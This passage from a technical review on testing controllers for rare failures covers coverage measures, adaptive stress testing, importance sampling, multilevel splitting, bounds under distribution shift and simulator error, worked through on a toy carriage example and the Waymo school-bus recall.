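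Covering every triple would take eight tests. With more factors, the number of tests needed to cover every triple remains manageable even when testing every complete combination is impossible. If the 32 attributes in the driving study by Ul Haq and colleagues had two settings each and no constraints, there would be 4.3 billion complete combinations but only 39,680 triples, and each test would cover 4,960 of them.

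### Complete and representative data

Cofer describes a draft aviation process that requires data to be both complete and representative of the operating domain. Data are complete if they include every condition, or every combination of conditions up to a chosen size, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in service.

A data set can easily be complete but not representative, or the reverse. The 12 carriage tests, one in the middle of each bin, are complete for bins of that width, but four of them start more than 2 m from the target, which happens in about 6 of every 100,000 runs in service. If the tester instead draws 10,000 starts from service conditions, the data are representative, but on average only 0.6 of those starts will fall in the four outermost bins combined. The sample will often miss all four bins, including the two where all the failures occur.

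A tester therefore needs both sets of runs and has to record which set each run came from, because mixing them would make the estimate of the failure probability unreliable.

Cofer thinks tests can cover some operating domains at high resolution if the controller has only a few numerical inputs. The previous section's calculation shows how closely spaced the tests must be if the engineer knows a limit on the slope. Camera images have far too many possible values for this, so Cofer asks whether engineers could measure completeness over scenarios instead of pixels, by counting combinations of weather, objects and lighting.

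### Conditions that nobody listed

A coverage figure for the operating domain depends on which factors are listed. If the engineers testing the taxiing aircraft left out the state of the runway, they could cover all eight combinations of sun, sky and wind while testing only on a dry runway.

| Coverage of the same eight tests | Runway state on the list | Runway state not on the list |
|---|---|---|
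| Single settings | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Pairs | 18 of 24 (75%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Triples | 20 of 32 (63%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The shorter list gives perfect scores and doesn't show the wet runway as a gap. The list in the driving study did include weather, so anyone who counted would notice that the recordings contained no rain.

Some researchers use a program to list the features that tests should cover. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, which uses a second network to summarise each input in a small number of features and then counts combinations of those features. This measure correlated strongly with finding faults, a better result than most neuron measures have achieved. But the second network learns its features from existing data, so it is unlikely to produce a feature for a condition missing from that data.

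Test results can sometimes reveal that a factor is missing. If two runs have the same settings for every listed factor but only one passes, the cause may be a missing factor or a difference between values in the same bin. Engineers can look for such pairs in recordings from real operation, where the runway is sometimes wet even if wetness isn't a listed factor. A simulator that only has a dry runway can't produce a pair that differs in wetness, however many runs it makes.

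## Can rare failures be found and counted with fewer tests?

Testers can use the results of earlier runs to steer later runs towards failure, rather than trying to raise coverage, and this can cut the number of runs a thousandfold. The reduction depends on the task. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the failure that is most likely in service, and estimating the probability of failure.

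On the carriage, it is easy to find a failure but hard to estimate how often failures occur in service. About one in six runs from evenly spread starts fails, so six such runs have a 65% chance of revealing the fault. But those six runs don't show that the fault occurs in only about 26 of every million runs in service.

### Searching for any failure

Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes a system break its requirement. The tester first turns the requirement into a robustness score, like the one that Cleaveland and colleagues use to measure risk. A violation makes the score negative. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The score of a run is then

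min over time of max(h − 500, v − 100),

where h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. Aircraft that pass 600 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically score 100, because the horizontal distance alone keeps them safe.

An optimisation program runs the simulation with trial disturbances, changes them to try to lower the robustness score, and repeats until the score is negative or the budget runs out. This works best if the score falls gradually as the danger grows. Corso and colleagues warn that robustness scores can change abruptly, and that quantities with large values can dominate the others.

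For the carriage, the final distance from the target is a poor score because it jumps without any earlier change that the program could follow. The time taken to come within 0.1 m of the target is a more useful score. It is 4.6 seconds from a start at 1 m and 6.0 seconds from 2 m, so a program that searches for slower runs will move the start outwards until the carriage gets stuck.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

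Falsification can return a failure that needs absurdly unlikely disturbances. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which chooses a disturbance at every time step. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this reward:

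- log p(a) for each disturbance a during the run, where p(a) is its probability density in the disturbance model;
- 0 at the end if the run failed;
- −α − c·d at the end if it didn't, where d is the closest distance to the other vehicle and α and c are constants.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a failed run is the logarithm of the probability density of its whole disturbance sequence. The penalty discourages safe runs, and the distance term gives a near miss a higher reward than a wide one. The adversary therefore learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

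Suppose the carriage starts at its target and receives a sudden jolt once a second for five seconds. The jolts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and between them the carriage covers 39% of the distance back to the target. A single jolt of 2.03 m would trap it beyond the spike. The most likely sequence that traps it is 0.17, 0.29, 0.47, 0.78 and 1.29 m, with each jolt adding to the displacement left from the earlier ones. This sequence is about 20 times as likely as the single large jolt with four jolts of zero. A short calculation finds the most likely sequence for the carriage, but for a complicated machine the adversary has to find it by trial.

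### A test on a commercial truck planner

Warner and colleagues tried two search methods on the software that plans the path of a self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops the software, supported the work and employs some of the researchers. The planner is conventional software that combines rules with mathematical optimisation. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

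The first method was adaptive stress testing. The second was diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on noise sequences. It keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and draws new sequences.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
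| Plain random noise | none | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 2,000 clean runs show only that the planner probably fails less than once in 670 runs, so they don't conflict with the collisions that the other methods found. Adaptive stress testing was by far the quickest way to produce collisions, but the collisions it found tended to follow a similar pattern. The noise that caused them was also much less likely than the noise behind the collisions found by diffusion-based sampling. Log-probabilities from runs of different lengths aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large given that adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures. Warner and colleagues noticed that the adversary often pushed the perceived position to the right before pushing it left, although only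 the leftward error was necessary for a collision.

Of the nine collisions in the diffusion-based test runs, four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². The other five were failures of the planner. To help diagnose failures, Warner and colleagues grouped the noise sequences from adaptive stress testing by their main patterns and reconstructed a typical sequence for each group. These typical sequences reproduced collisions in every scenario the team tried.

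The adversary that causes a collision in 94.6% of runs chooses the noise to make the truck collide, so that figure does not estimate the truck's collision rate in service. The other percentages in the table do not estimate it either.

### Learning from weaker controllers

A controller that almost never fails gives a search program little to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore used earlier versions of the same neural-network controller, which failed more often. They fitted a second network to the results recorded during the controller's training, to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the simulation for the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run failed.

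They tested five controllers for a simulated racing car and five for a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet. For the median car controller, random testing needed 1,000 runs on average to find a crash, and the guided search needed 5. For the median humanoid controller, random testing needed 110,000 runs to find a fall, and the guided search needed 33. Random testing needed more runs for a 95% chance of seeing that controller fall than the controller had needed for training, which took fewer than 300,000. The guided search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

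The method assumes that the weaker versions of the controller fail in similar ways to the final one. If training removes the common faults but leaves or creates an unrelated one, the predictor has no examples of it. A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, had a related problem. One humanoid controller no longer failed from any of those conditions but still failed from others.

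### Counting with weights

To estimate how often failures occur, the tester needs to know how much more often the search produces each condition than service does. Importance sampling uses this ratio to correct the count. Let f(x) be the probability density of condition x in service, and let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The failure probability is

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

Multiplying and dividing by another density q(x), from which the tester will draw the runs, gives

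p = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

This is the average of I(x)·w(x) over draws from q, where w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run. The estimate from n runs is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

It is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that can occur in service. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) (E[w² I] − p²),

where the average E is over draws from q. The ideal q would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in service. Every weight would then equal p, and the variance would be zero. But a tester who could construct this distribution would already know p.

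Shifting the starting positions of the carriage comes close enough. Suppose the tester centres them on 2 m instead of 0, with the same spread as in service. The weight is then

w(e) = exp(8 − 8e),

so a failed run from 2.1 m counts as about 1/6,600 of a failure. A few starts lie beyond the edge of the domain at 3 m, but their weights are too small to matter.

| | Plain sampling | Sampling around 2 m |
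|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 1 in 39,000 | 48% |
| Variance of a single run, divided by p² | 39,000 | 4.6 |
| Runs needed for a 10% relative error | 3.9 million | 460 |

The number of runs in the last row is the variance in the row above divided by 0.1². The number of runs falls by a factor of about 8,500.

Disturbances that change at every time step make this much harder. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its individual disturbances. The plant and controller follow the same rules under both distributions, so their terms cancel. If the weights are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 0.05, the product of 200 of them has a variance of 1.05²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 17,000. A few runs with very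 large weights can then dominate the estimate.

The best q changes if chance still affects the outcome after the tester has chosen the starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues show that the tester should then multiply the service density by the square root of the probability of failure from each start. The multiplier for a start that always leads to failure is therefore ten times, rather than a hundred times, the multiplier for one that leads to failure 1% of the time.

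They used their failure predictor in this way to estimate failure probabilities to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. This took 750 runs for the car controller, compared with 11,000 with plain sampling, and 15,000 runs for the humanoid controller, compared with 510,000. The estimates also helped them choose among 50 versions of the humanoid controller. After 500,000 runs of plain testing, 36 versions had never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the weighted estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one plain testing would select on average.

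### Moving the sampler towards failure

The tester could centre the carriage's starts on 2 m only because the location of the fault was already known. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable distribution in stages:

1. Draw a set of runs from the current distribution and rank them by how dangerous they are.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth.
3. Fit a new distribution to these runs, using the weights so that conditions common in service count for more.
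4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the runs fail. Fit the distribution to the failures, and use it for the final estimate.

Suppose the tester ranks the carriage's runs by how far to the right they start, keeps the spread at 0.5 m and adjusts only the centre. With large samples, the centre moves from 0 to 0.88 m, then to 1.66 m and finally to 2.14 m. Three rounds of 1,000 runs, plus about 460 for the estimate, bring the total to roughly 3,500 runs.

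The ranking is essential because, if the tester recorded only passes and failures, the first 1,000 runs would have a 2.5% chance of containing a failure, and without one the program would have nothing to fit. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their controllers for this reason. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes an improved version that weights runs by how close they come to failure, so it can use all of them instead of only the top tenth.

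### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to choose a family of distributions. It treats a rare failure as a series of more common events and multiplies their probabilities:

p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × …

For the carriage, a tenth of all starts in service lie beyond 0.64 m. A tenth of those lie beyond 1.16 m, a tenth of those beyond 1.55 m, and a tenth of those beyond 1.86 m. About 25.5% of the last group lie beyond 2.025 m and fail. The fraction of all starts that fail is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.255, or about 26 in a million.

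At each level, the program discards the runs that fell short, copies the survivors and changes the copies slightly. It accepts changes so that the copies still follow the service distribution beyond that level. With 1,000 independent runs at each of the five stages, the relative error of the final estimate would be about 20%, compared with 280% for 5,000 plain runs. The real error of splitting is somewhat larger because the copies resemble each other.

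*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a penalty that becomes steeper at each stage. It also uses the slope of the safety score to move runs towards failure, and neural networks to reshape the space of conditions so that successive stages overlap more. Under ideal conditions, the number of tests needed grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/p. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million then requires four times as many tests, whereas plain sampling requires a thousand times as many.

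Sinha and colleagues tested a small neural network that drives a toy car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that this controller meets its performance requirement from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million runs. Over ten trials, the average squared relative error in the estimated failure rate was 0.09 for their method, 0.24 for plain sampling and 0.54 for multilevel splitting.

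Splitting may have done worse than plain sampling here only by chance. Each trial was limited to 100,000 runs, in which plain sampling should produce 1.6 failures on average. That implies an average squared error of about 0.6, so plain sampling's result of 0.24 was probably lucky. In other tests, splitting reduced the error from 1.10 to 0.03 for a rocket landing, but only from 1.09 to 1.02 for one of two networks that drive a racing car.

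The two racing networks had nearly equal average scores, 903 and 899. The probability of a disastrous score below 150 was about 25 in a million for the first and 9.5 in a million for the second. The network with the slightly lower average was therefore safer. Plain sampling with the same testing budget could not distinguish the two networks at such low scores.

### Replacing most runs with a surrogate

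A surrogate, the fast approximation that analysts also use for sensitivity indices, can further reduce the number of simulations. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a surrogate that predicts the chance of failure for each condition and how uncertain that prediction is. Their program chooses three new tests at a time: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to how often those conditions occur in service.

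After each round, the program refits the surrogate. At the end, it estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes almost no compute. Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach. They report that the method gives a more accurate estimate than other methods with far fewer runs.

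For the carriage, the 13-point closed-loop sweep and five further runs placed the boundary between successful and failed starts between 2.016 and 2.031 m. If every start beyond the boundary fails and every other start succeeds, the failure probability is between 24 and 28 in a million. Under that assumption, the 18 runs give a narrower range than 460 runs of importance sampling.

The answer is reliable only if the surrogate is accurate between the tests. None of the 18 tests started between 1.5 and 2.0 m. If some other fault made the carriage fail from every start between 1.6 and 1.9 m, all 18 results would be the same, but the true failure probability would be about 25 times as high. More importance sampling on the surrogate would not reveal the mistake.

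### A failure on the other side

Importance sampling doesn't need a surrogate, but it can produce a similar error. Suppose the carriage has a second spike, a mirror image of the first, at −2.05 m. The carriage now also gets stuck when it starts below −2.025 m, and the true failure probability doubles to 51 in a million.

A tester who draws 460 starts around 2 m will still report 26 in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. The estimate is still correct on average because the sampler can produce a start below −2.025 m, but it does so only once in about 2.4 quadrillion draws. Such a run has a weight of more than 30 billion, so a single one among the 460 would raise the estimated "probability" to about 70 million. In practice none appears, so the calculated error does not account for the missing failures.

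Delecki and colleagues observed this in a simulated pendulum that a conventional controller kept upright. Random torques made it fall to the left or right in about 20 of every million runs. They compared several methods in ten trials of 50,000 runs each. A cross-entropy sampler that used the same torque distribution in every state learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points between trials.

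In their own method, a neural network chooses the torque distribution based on the pendulum's state. It learned to push left when the pendulum leaned left and right when it leaned right, so a single sampler covered both kinds of fall. The method's average error was −4%. The reference value came from 10 million plain runs with about 200 failures and is uncertain by about 7%, so the error could be due to chance.

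The method also had the smallest average errors in the three other tests: a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. In the collision-avoidance test, the cross-entropy sampler favoured intruders below the aircraft, while the new method sampled intruders above and below equally. The results on these four simulated systems are encouraging, but a tester working on a new machine would have no reference value to reveal that the method had missed a kind of failure.

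Gao and Karniadakis constructed a mathematical test with three separate failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. They ran each method 50 times and compared the average estimate with the result of 100 million plain samples. These are the results for the rarest failures:

| Sampler | Error of the average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed, three components | 24% | 7% |
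| Light-tailed, six components | 31% | 32% |
| With a heavy-tailed part | 8% | 15% |

The components are separate clusters of samples that the program can place in different failure regions. Three should have been enough for three regions, but the sampler missed the third, and doubling the number of components didn't help. The three-component sampler gave the most consistent answers, so a tester who repeated the study would have become more confident in a wrong result.

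### Remedies and their limits

A light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, almost never produces values far from its centre. A heavy-tailed distribution produces them much more often. If the tester of the carriage replaces the normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, also centred at 2 m and with a width of 0.5 m, about 3.5 of 460 starts will lie between −3 and −2.025 m on average. The second defect then has a 97% chance of showing up.

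A heavy-tailed sampler becomes less useful with many inputs because it has to cover a far larger space. Gao and Karniadakis therefore make the tails lighter as the number of inputs grows. They also phase out the heavy-tailed part over successive rounds, so the final estimate comes almost entirely from a light-tailed sampler. If the early rounds miss a failure region, the final round has little chance of finding it. This may be why the error in their hardest test was still 8%.

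Another remedy is to draw some of the runs from the original service distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use it to check sets of starting conditions that a simplified model has classified as safe. They first learn which part of the set looks dangerous in a more accurate simulation. They then draw a share α of the runs from a distribution s(x) concentrated on that part and the rest from service:

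q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) f(x).

Since q is never smaller than (1 − α) f, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit gives a guarantee that the ordinary error estimate lacks. With confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √[2V ln(2/β)/n] + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)],

where V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample. The guarantee holds even if s misses a failure region entirely.

Dietrich and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, using α = 0.15, a million runs and a confidence of 99.9999%. The upper limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial formula and a true value of about 1.37%. The learned region missed some failures, but the limit was still valid.

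The method is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose the tester of the carriage draws 90% of the starts around 2 m and 10% from service. If there is a single defect, 10% accuracy takes 520 runs instead of 460, which is only slightly more. But after 460 runs, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 19%, whereas 460 plain runs without a failure would give 0.65%. Only 46 of the runs start from service conditions, and each has a 1-in-39,000 chance of revealing a second defect on the left. The tester would need about 1.2 million runs in total for a 95% chance of finding that defect.

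The last term of the formula accounts for this weakness. At 95% confidence, this term is never below 8.6/n, even if α is close to zero, while n plain runs without a failure give a limit of 3/n. This particular guarantee therefore improves on plain sampling only when plain sampling would produce a couple of dozen failures. Mixing in the service distribution keeps the tester from claiming too much, but it doesn't let the tester prove with few tests that failures are rare.

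Testers can also repeat the search from different places. If each search of the carriage is equally likely to end at either defect, five searches have a 94% chance of finding both. Testers can then start half the runs around 2 m and half around −2 m, and 460 runs are again enough for 10% accuracy. But if only one search in 20 leads to the second defect, five searches have a 23% chance of finding it. Testers don't know these odds in advance, and even if five searches all end at the same failure, there may be another.

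### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure doesn't set an upper limit on the failure probability, because the program chose the conditions by its own rules. Failure-free runs sampled from service do set such a limit. The search shows only that this method found no failure within its budget, using these disturbances. For example, a program that varied only the wind, with the carriage starting near its target, would never find a failure.

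The settings of a test method can greatly affect how many failures it finds. When Warner and colleagues prepared their truck tests, they tried different settings for adaptive stress testing, with 300 runs each. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of the runs ended in a collision, compared with only 3% at both 0.001 and 0.00005. The planner, the scenario and the noise model were the same each time. With a more reliable planner, a poor setting could easily have produced no collisions, and the team might have wrongly concluded that the planner was the reason.

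A tester can check a search by planting a known fault in a copy of the controller, as the organisers of the verification competition hide counterexamples in their problems. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find other faults is little evidence that none exist. If it finds the planted fault, the search can find faults of that kind, at least when they are as easy to reach.

A separate set of plain random runs also helps. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both estimators side by side and using the plain estimate if it includes at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain sampling. If the plain runs contain no failures, they still support the binomial limit, which doesn't depend on whether the search covered the right region. For the carriage with two defects, 60,000 plain runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and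 about half the time the first failure would come from the side that the sampler around 2 m never reaches.

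## What if service conditions differ from test conditions?

The binomial limit from plain random runs holds only if testers draw those runs from the conditions the controller meets in service. For the carriage, the starting errors in service have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If that spread changes, the failure probability changes too, even though the network's weights stay the same.

| Standard deviation of the starting error | Failure probability | Compared with 0.50 m |
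|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 1 in 4.9 million | 1/124 |
| 0.50 m | 1 in 39,000 | 1 |
| 0.55 m | 1 in 8,700 | 4.5 times |
| 0.60 m | 1 in 2,700 | 14 times |
| 0.70 m | 1 in 525 | 75 times |

A 10% wider spread multiplies the failures by 4.5, because the dangerous starts lie far out in the tail, where a small change in spread has a large effect. If a tester sees no failures in 10,000 runs with a spread of 0.5 m, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 3,300. If the spread in service is 0.7 m, the actual failure rate is about six times that limit.

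### How far the failure probability can move

Let q(x) be the probability density of condition x during testing and f(x) its density in service. As in importance sampling, I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Then

p_service = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

If the ratio f(x)/q(x) is never larger than M, it follows that

p_service ≤ M × p_test.

For a change from 0.5 to 0.7 m, the ratio is 0.71 at the target, about 40 at the spike and about 4,800 at the edge of the domain, 3 m out. M is therefore 4,800, and the bound on the failure probability in service is 12%, while the true value is 0.19%. The bound is loose because it allows for all the failures being at the edge. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, the tester would need about 14 million clean runs at 0.5 m, compared with 3,000 under the real service conditions.

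The second bound uses the total variation distance,

d = ½ ∫ |f(x) − q(x)| dx,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of conditions. The conditions that cause failure are one such set, so

p_service ≤ p_test + d.

Here d is 0.16, which gives a bound of 16%. With this method, claiming fewer than one failure in 1,000 requires d to be below 0.001, so the standard deviation in service would have to match the one in the tests to within about a millimetre.

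Neither bound helps with conditions that the tests never included. Suppose every test is on a dry track, but one service run in 100 is on ice. Because q is zero for ice, M is infinite and d is at least 0.01. Even ten million clean runs on the dry track leave the second bound at 1% or more, because every icy run could fail. An engineer who doesn't know about the ice would also miscalculate both bounds.

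### The controller changes what it sees

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while the right command for each input stays the same. In closed loop, the controller itself can cause this shift. In a ten-second run starting at 3 m, a defect-free controller keeps the carriage between 2.00 and 2.10 m for only 0.1 seconds, or 1% of the run. With the defective controller, the carriage gets stuck in that interval and spends 93% of the run there. Data recorded with the defect-free controller therefore contain very few of the inputs that matter most in a failed run.

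Small open-loop error rates can grow in the same way. Suppose a network has a 1-in-1,000 chance at each step of making a mistake that takes the machine into unfamiliar states, where the network makes a mistake at every later step. An open-loop test on recorded states predicts one bad command in 1,000 steps. In closed loop, the average is about 370 bad commands over the same number of steps. If the machine instead returns to familiar states within ten steps, the average is at most about 10. Two networks with the same open-loop score can thus perform very differently in closed loop. This helps to explain the weak correlations that Ul Haq and colleagues found between open-loop and closed-loop scores for steering networks.

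Training data may contain little information about behavior that matters in service, as in Lippi's simulation of a joint. A conventional controller moved the joint along a sine wave of 0.3 radians, and the network learned from 150 recorded samples to correct the remaining error. In such small movements, the joint's nonlinear stiffness contributes at most 0.15 × 0.3³, or 0.004 radians per step, which is about a sixth of the typical noise. The network fitted the recorded data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0001, but had hardly any chance to learn the stiffness. Lippi then froze the network's weights and tested it on larger movements, where 64 of 100 runs diverged.

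In the 36 other runs, the average squared tracking error was 0.12 with the network and 0.20 with the conventional controller alone. These averages exclude the 64 runs in which the network lost control, so comparing only the averages would make it seem that the network had improved the system.

Lippi attributes the divergence to the network's effect on its own inputs. But the task also changed, since the joint had to make larger movements than in training. Running the frozen network on the original 0.3-radian wave would show how much divergence the network's effect on its inputs causes when the task stays the same.

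Letting the network keep learning during operation reduced the error to 0.0044, but only with a suitable learning rate. The error was 0.71 when the rate was too low, and 19.3 when the rate was high and the size of each correction had no limit. Both are worse than the conventional controller alone. In a separate comparison, a conventional adaptive controller, which has no neural network, reached 0.0062. Continued learning also restarts the count of clean runs because it changes the controller.

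Engineers can instead collect better training data. In DAgger, a method Lippi mentions, engineers run the network, record the states it reaches, ask an expert for the right command in each state, and retrain the network. The expert must know the right command even in states that a good controller would never reach. Cavallazzi and colleagues also retrained their flow controller on data from its own closed-loop runs.

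### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can draw its conditions from the right distribution and still respond to them differently from the real machine. Oksanen moved a steering network from one simulated tractor to another with slower steering, and it failed on most of its test paths. If the first tractor had been the simulator and the second the real machine, tests in the simulator would not have revealed the problem.

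A simulator that makes the task look harder can be just as misleading. For example, random noise in the position readings hides the carriage's fault, so if the simulated sensor were much noisier than the real one, the failures would occur in service but not in the tests.

To measure the simulator's error, the engineer can repeat real runs in the simulator under the same conditions. Let D be the share of conditions in which the simulated machine passes and the real one fails. Then

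p_real ≤ p_sim + D.

Suppose a million simulated runs all pass, and 300 real runs pass both on the machine and in the simulator. By the rule of three, the upper limit on p_sim is 0.0003%, but the upper limit on D is 1%. The 300 real runs alone would have given the same 1% limit. An engineer therefore can't use a simulator to prove that failures are rare without some other reason to trust it, such as measurements of each part of the machine.

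A simulator is more useful when failures are common. Suppose a real machine fails in 10% of runs, and the simulator disagrees with it in 2% of runs, equally often in each direction. The engineer can estimate the simulated failure rate, p_sim, from very many simulated runs and add the average difference between real and simulated results. This estimate needs about 200 real runs for a standard error of one percentage point, compared with 900 without the simulator.

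Even rare simulated failures are useful, because the engineer can recreate the most serious ones on the real machine. If a failure doesn't recur there, that suggests an error in the simulator. This check won't find simulator errors that hide failures, because the engineer has no simulated failure to recreate.

### Driverless cars and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the road past the stop arm. Media coverage led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to open an investigation, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's fleet had by then driven more than 100 million miles and was adding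 about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on.

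School buses were therefore among the conditions Waymo had listed. The failure occurred only when the car had to wait for a bus and also judged that it was in the bus's way. The tests before the August release may have omitted this combination or included it too rarely to produce a failure, but the recall notice gives no details of them.

It is also unclear how far a learned component was to blame, because Waymo does not say whether the changed predictor is a neural network. Even if it is, the fault arose from the way its predictions affected an older feature. An open-loop test of the predictor could have shown better accuracy while the complete car became worse at waiting for school buses.

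A fault that is rare per mile can be fairly common in the situation that triggers it. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. That is about one per 1.3 million miles driven by the whole fleet. Crash statistics did not include these events because there were no collisions. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If the number is 3,000, Austin's cases alone are one in 2,000 encounters, and the rate within Austin must have been higher because only some of those encounters happened there.

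Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million in the eight weeks between the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault and the last update.

Five of Austin's 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some cars may still have had the old software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January. Allowing for about three weeks of holidays, the earlier rate would have produced nine more violations instead of four. If nothing had improved, a difference this large would have about a 1-in-18 chance of occurring, so the figures support Waymo's claim that the update helped, but not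 strongly.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, describes this sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but a closed-loop test would have to include the remote assistant to reproduce this failure.

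Other evidence suggests that the August release was not the only problem. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

NHTSA opened a second investigation on 9 November 2026 to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record and report each violation. Austin could count its cases because its buses carry cameras.

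### Testing for conditions that may change

Testers can prepare for a change by varying the test conditions more than they expect service conditions to vary. If the starting errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 m in the tests and 0.5 m in service, the ratio f/q never exceeds 1.4. The bound from 10,000 runs without a failure therefore rises only from 3 to 4.2 failures in 10,000. The carriage would not pass this test, because about 19 of the 10,000 runs would fail.

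The tester can then reweight the results for different service conditions with importance-sampling weights. About 67,000 runs at 0.7 m are enough to estimate the failure probability at 0.5 m to within 10%, whereas plain sampling at 0.5 m needs 3.9 million. Reweighting is wasteful in the opposite direction, because estimating the failure probability at 0.7 m from runs at 0.5 m would take about 8.5 million runs, while fresh runs at 0.7 m would take 52,000. Reweighting also requires the tester to know how often each condition occurs in service. Like the bounds, it can't account for a condition missing from the tests.

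If the service distribution is uncertain, the engineer can calculate the worst result over a whole family of distributions. Suppose the engineer trusts only the mean and standard deviation of the carriage's starting error, 0 and 0.5 m. The largest possible probability of a start at or beyond a distance a is then

σ² / (σ² + a²),

which is 5.7% for a = 2.025 m. This is about 2,200 times the value for a normal distribution. It occurs if 5.7% of starts lie exactly at 2.025 m and all the others at −0.12 m, which is hardly a realistic pattern.

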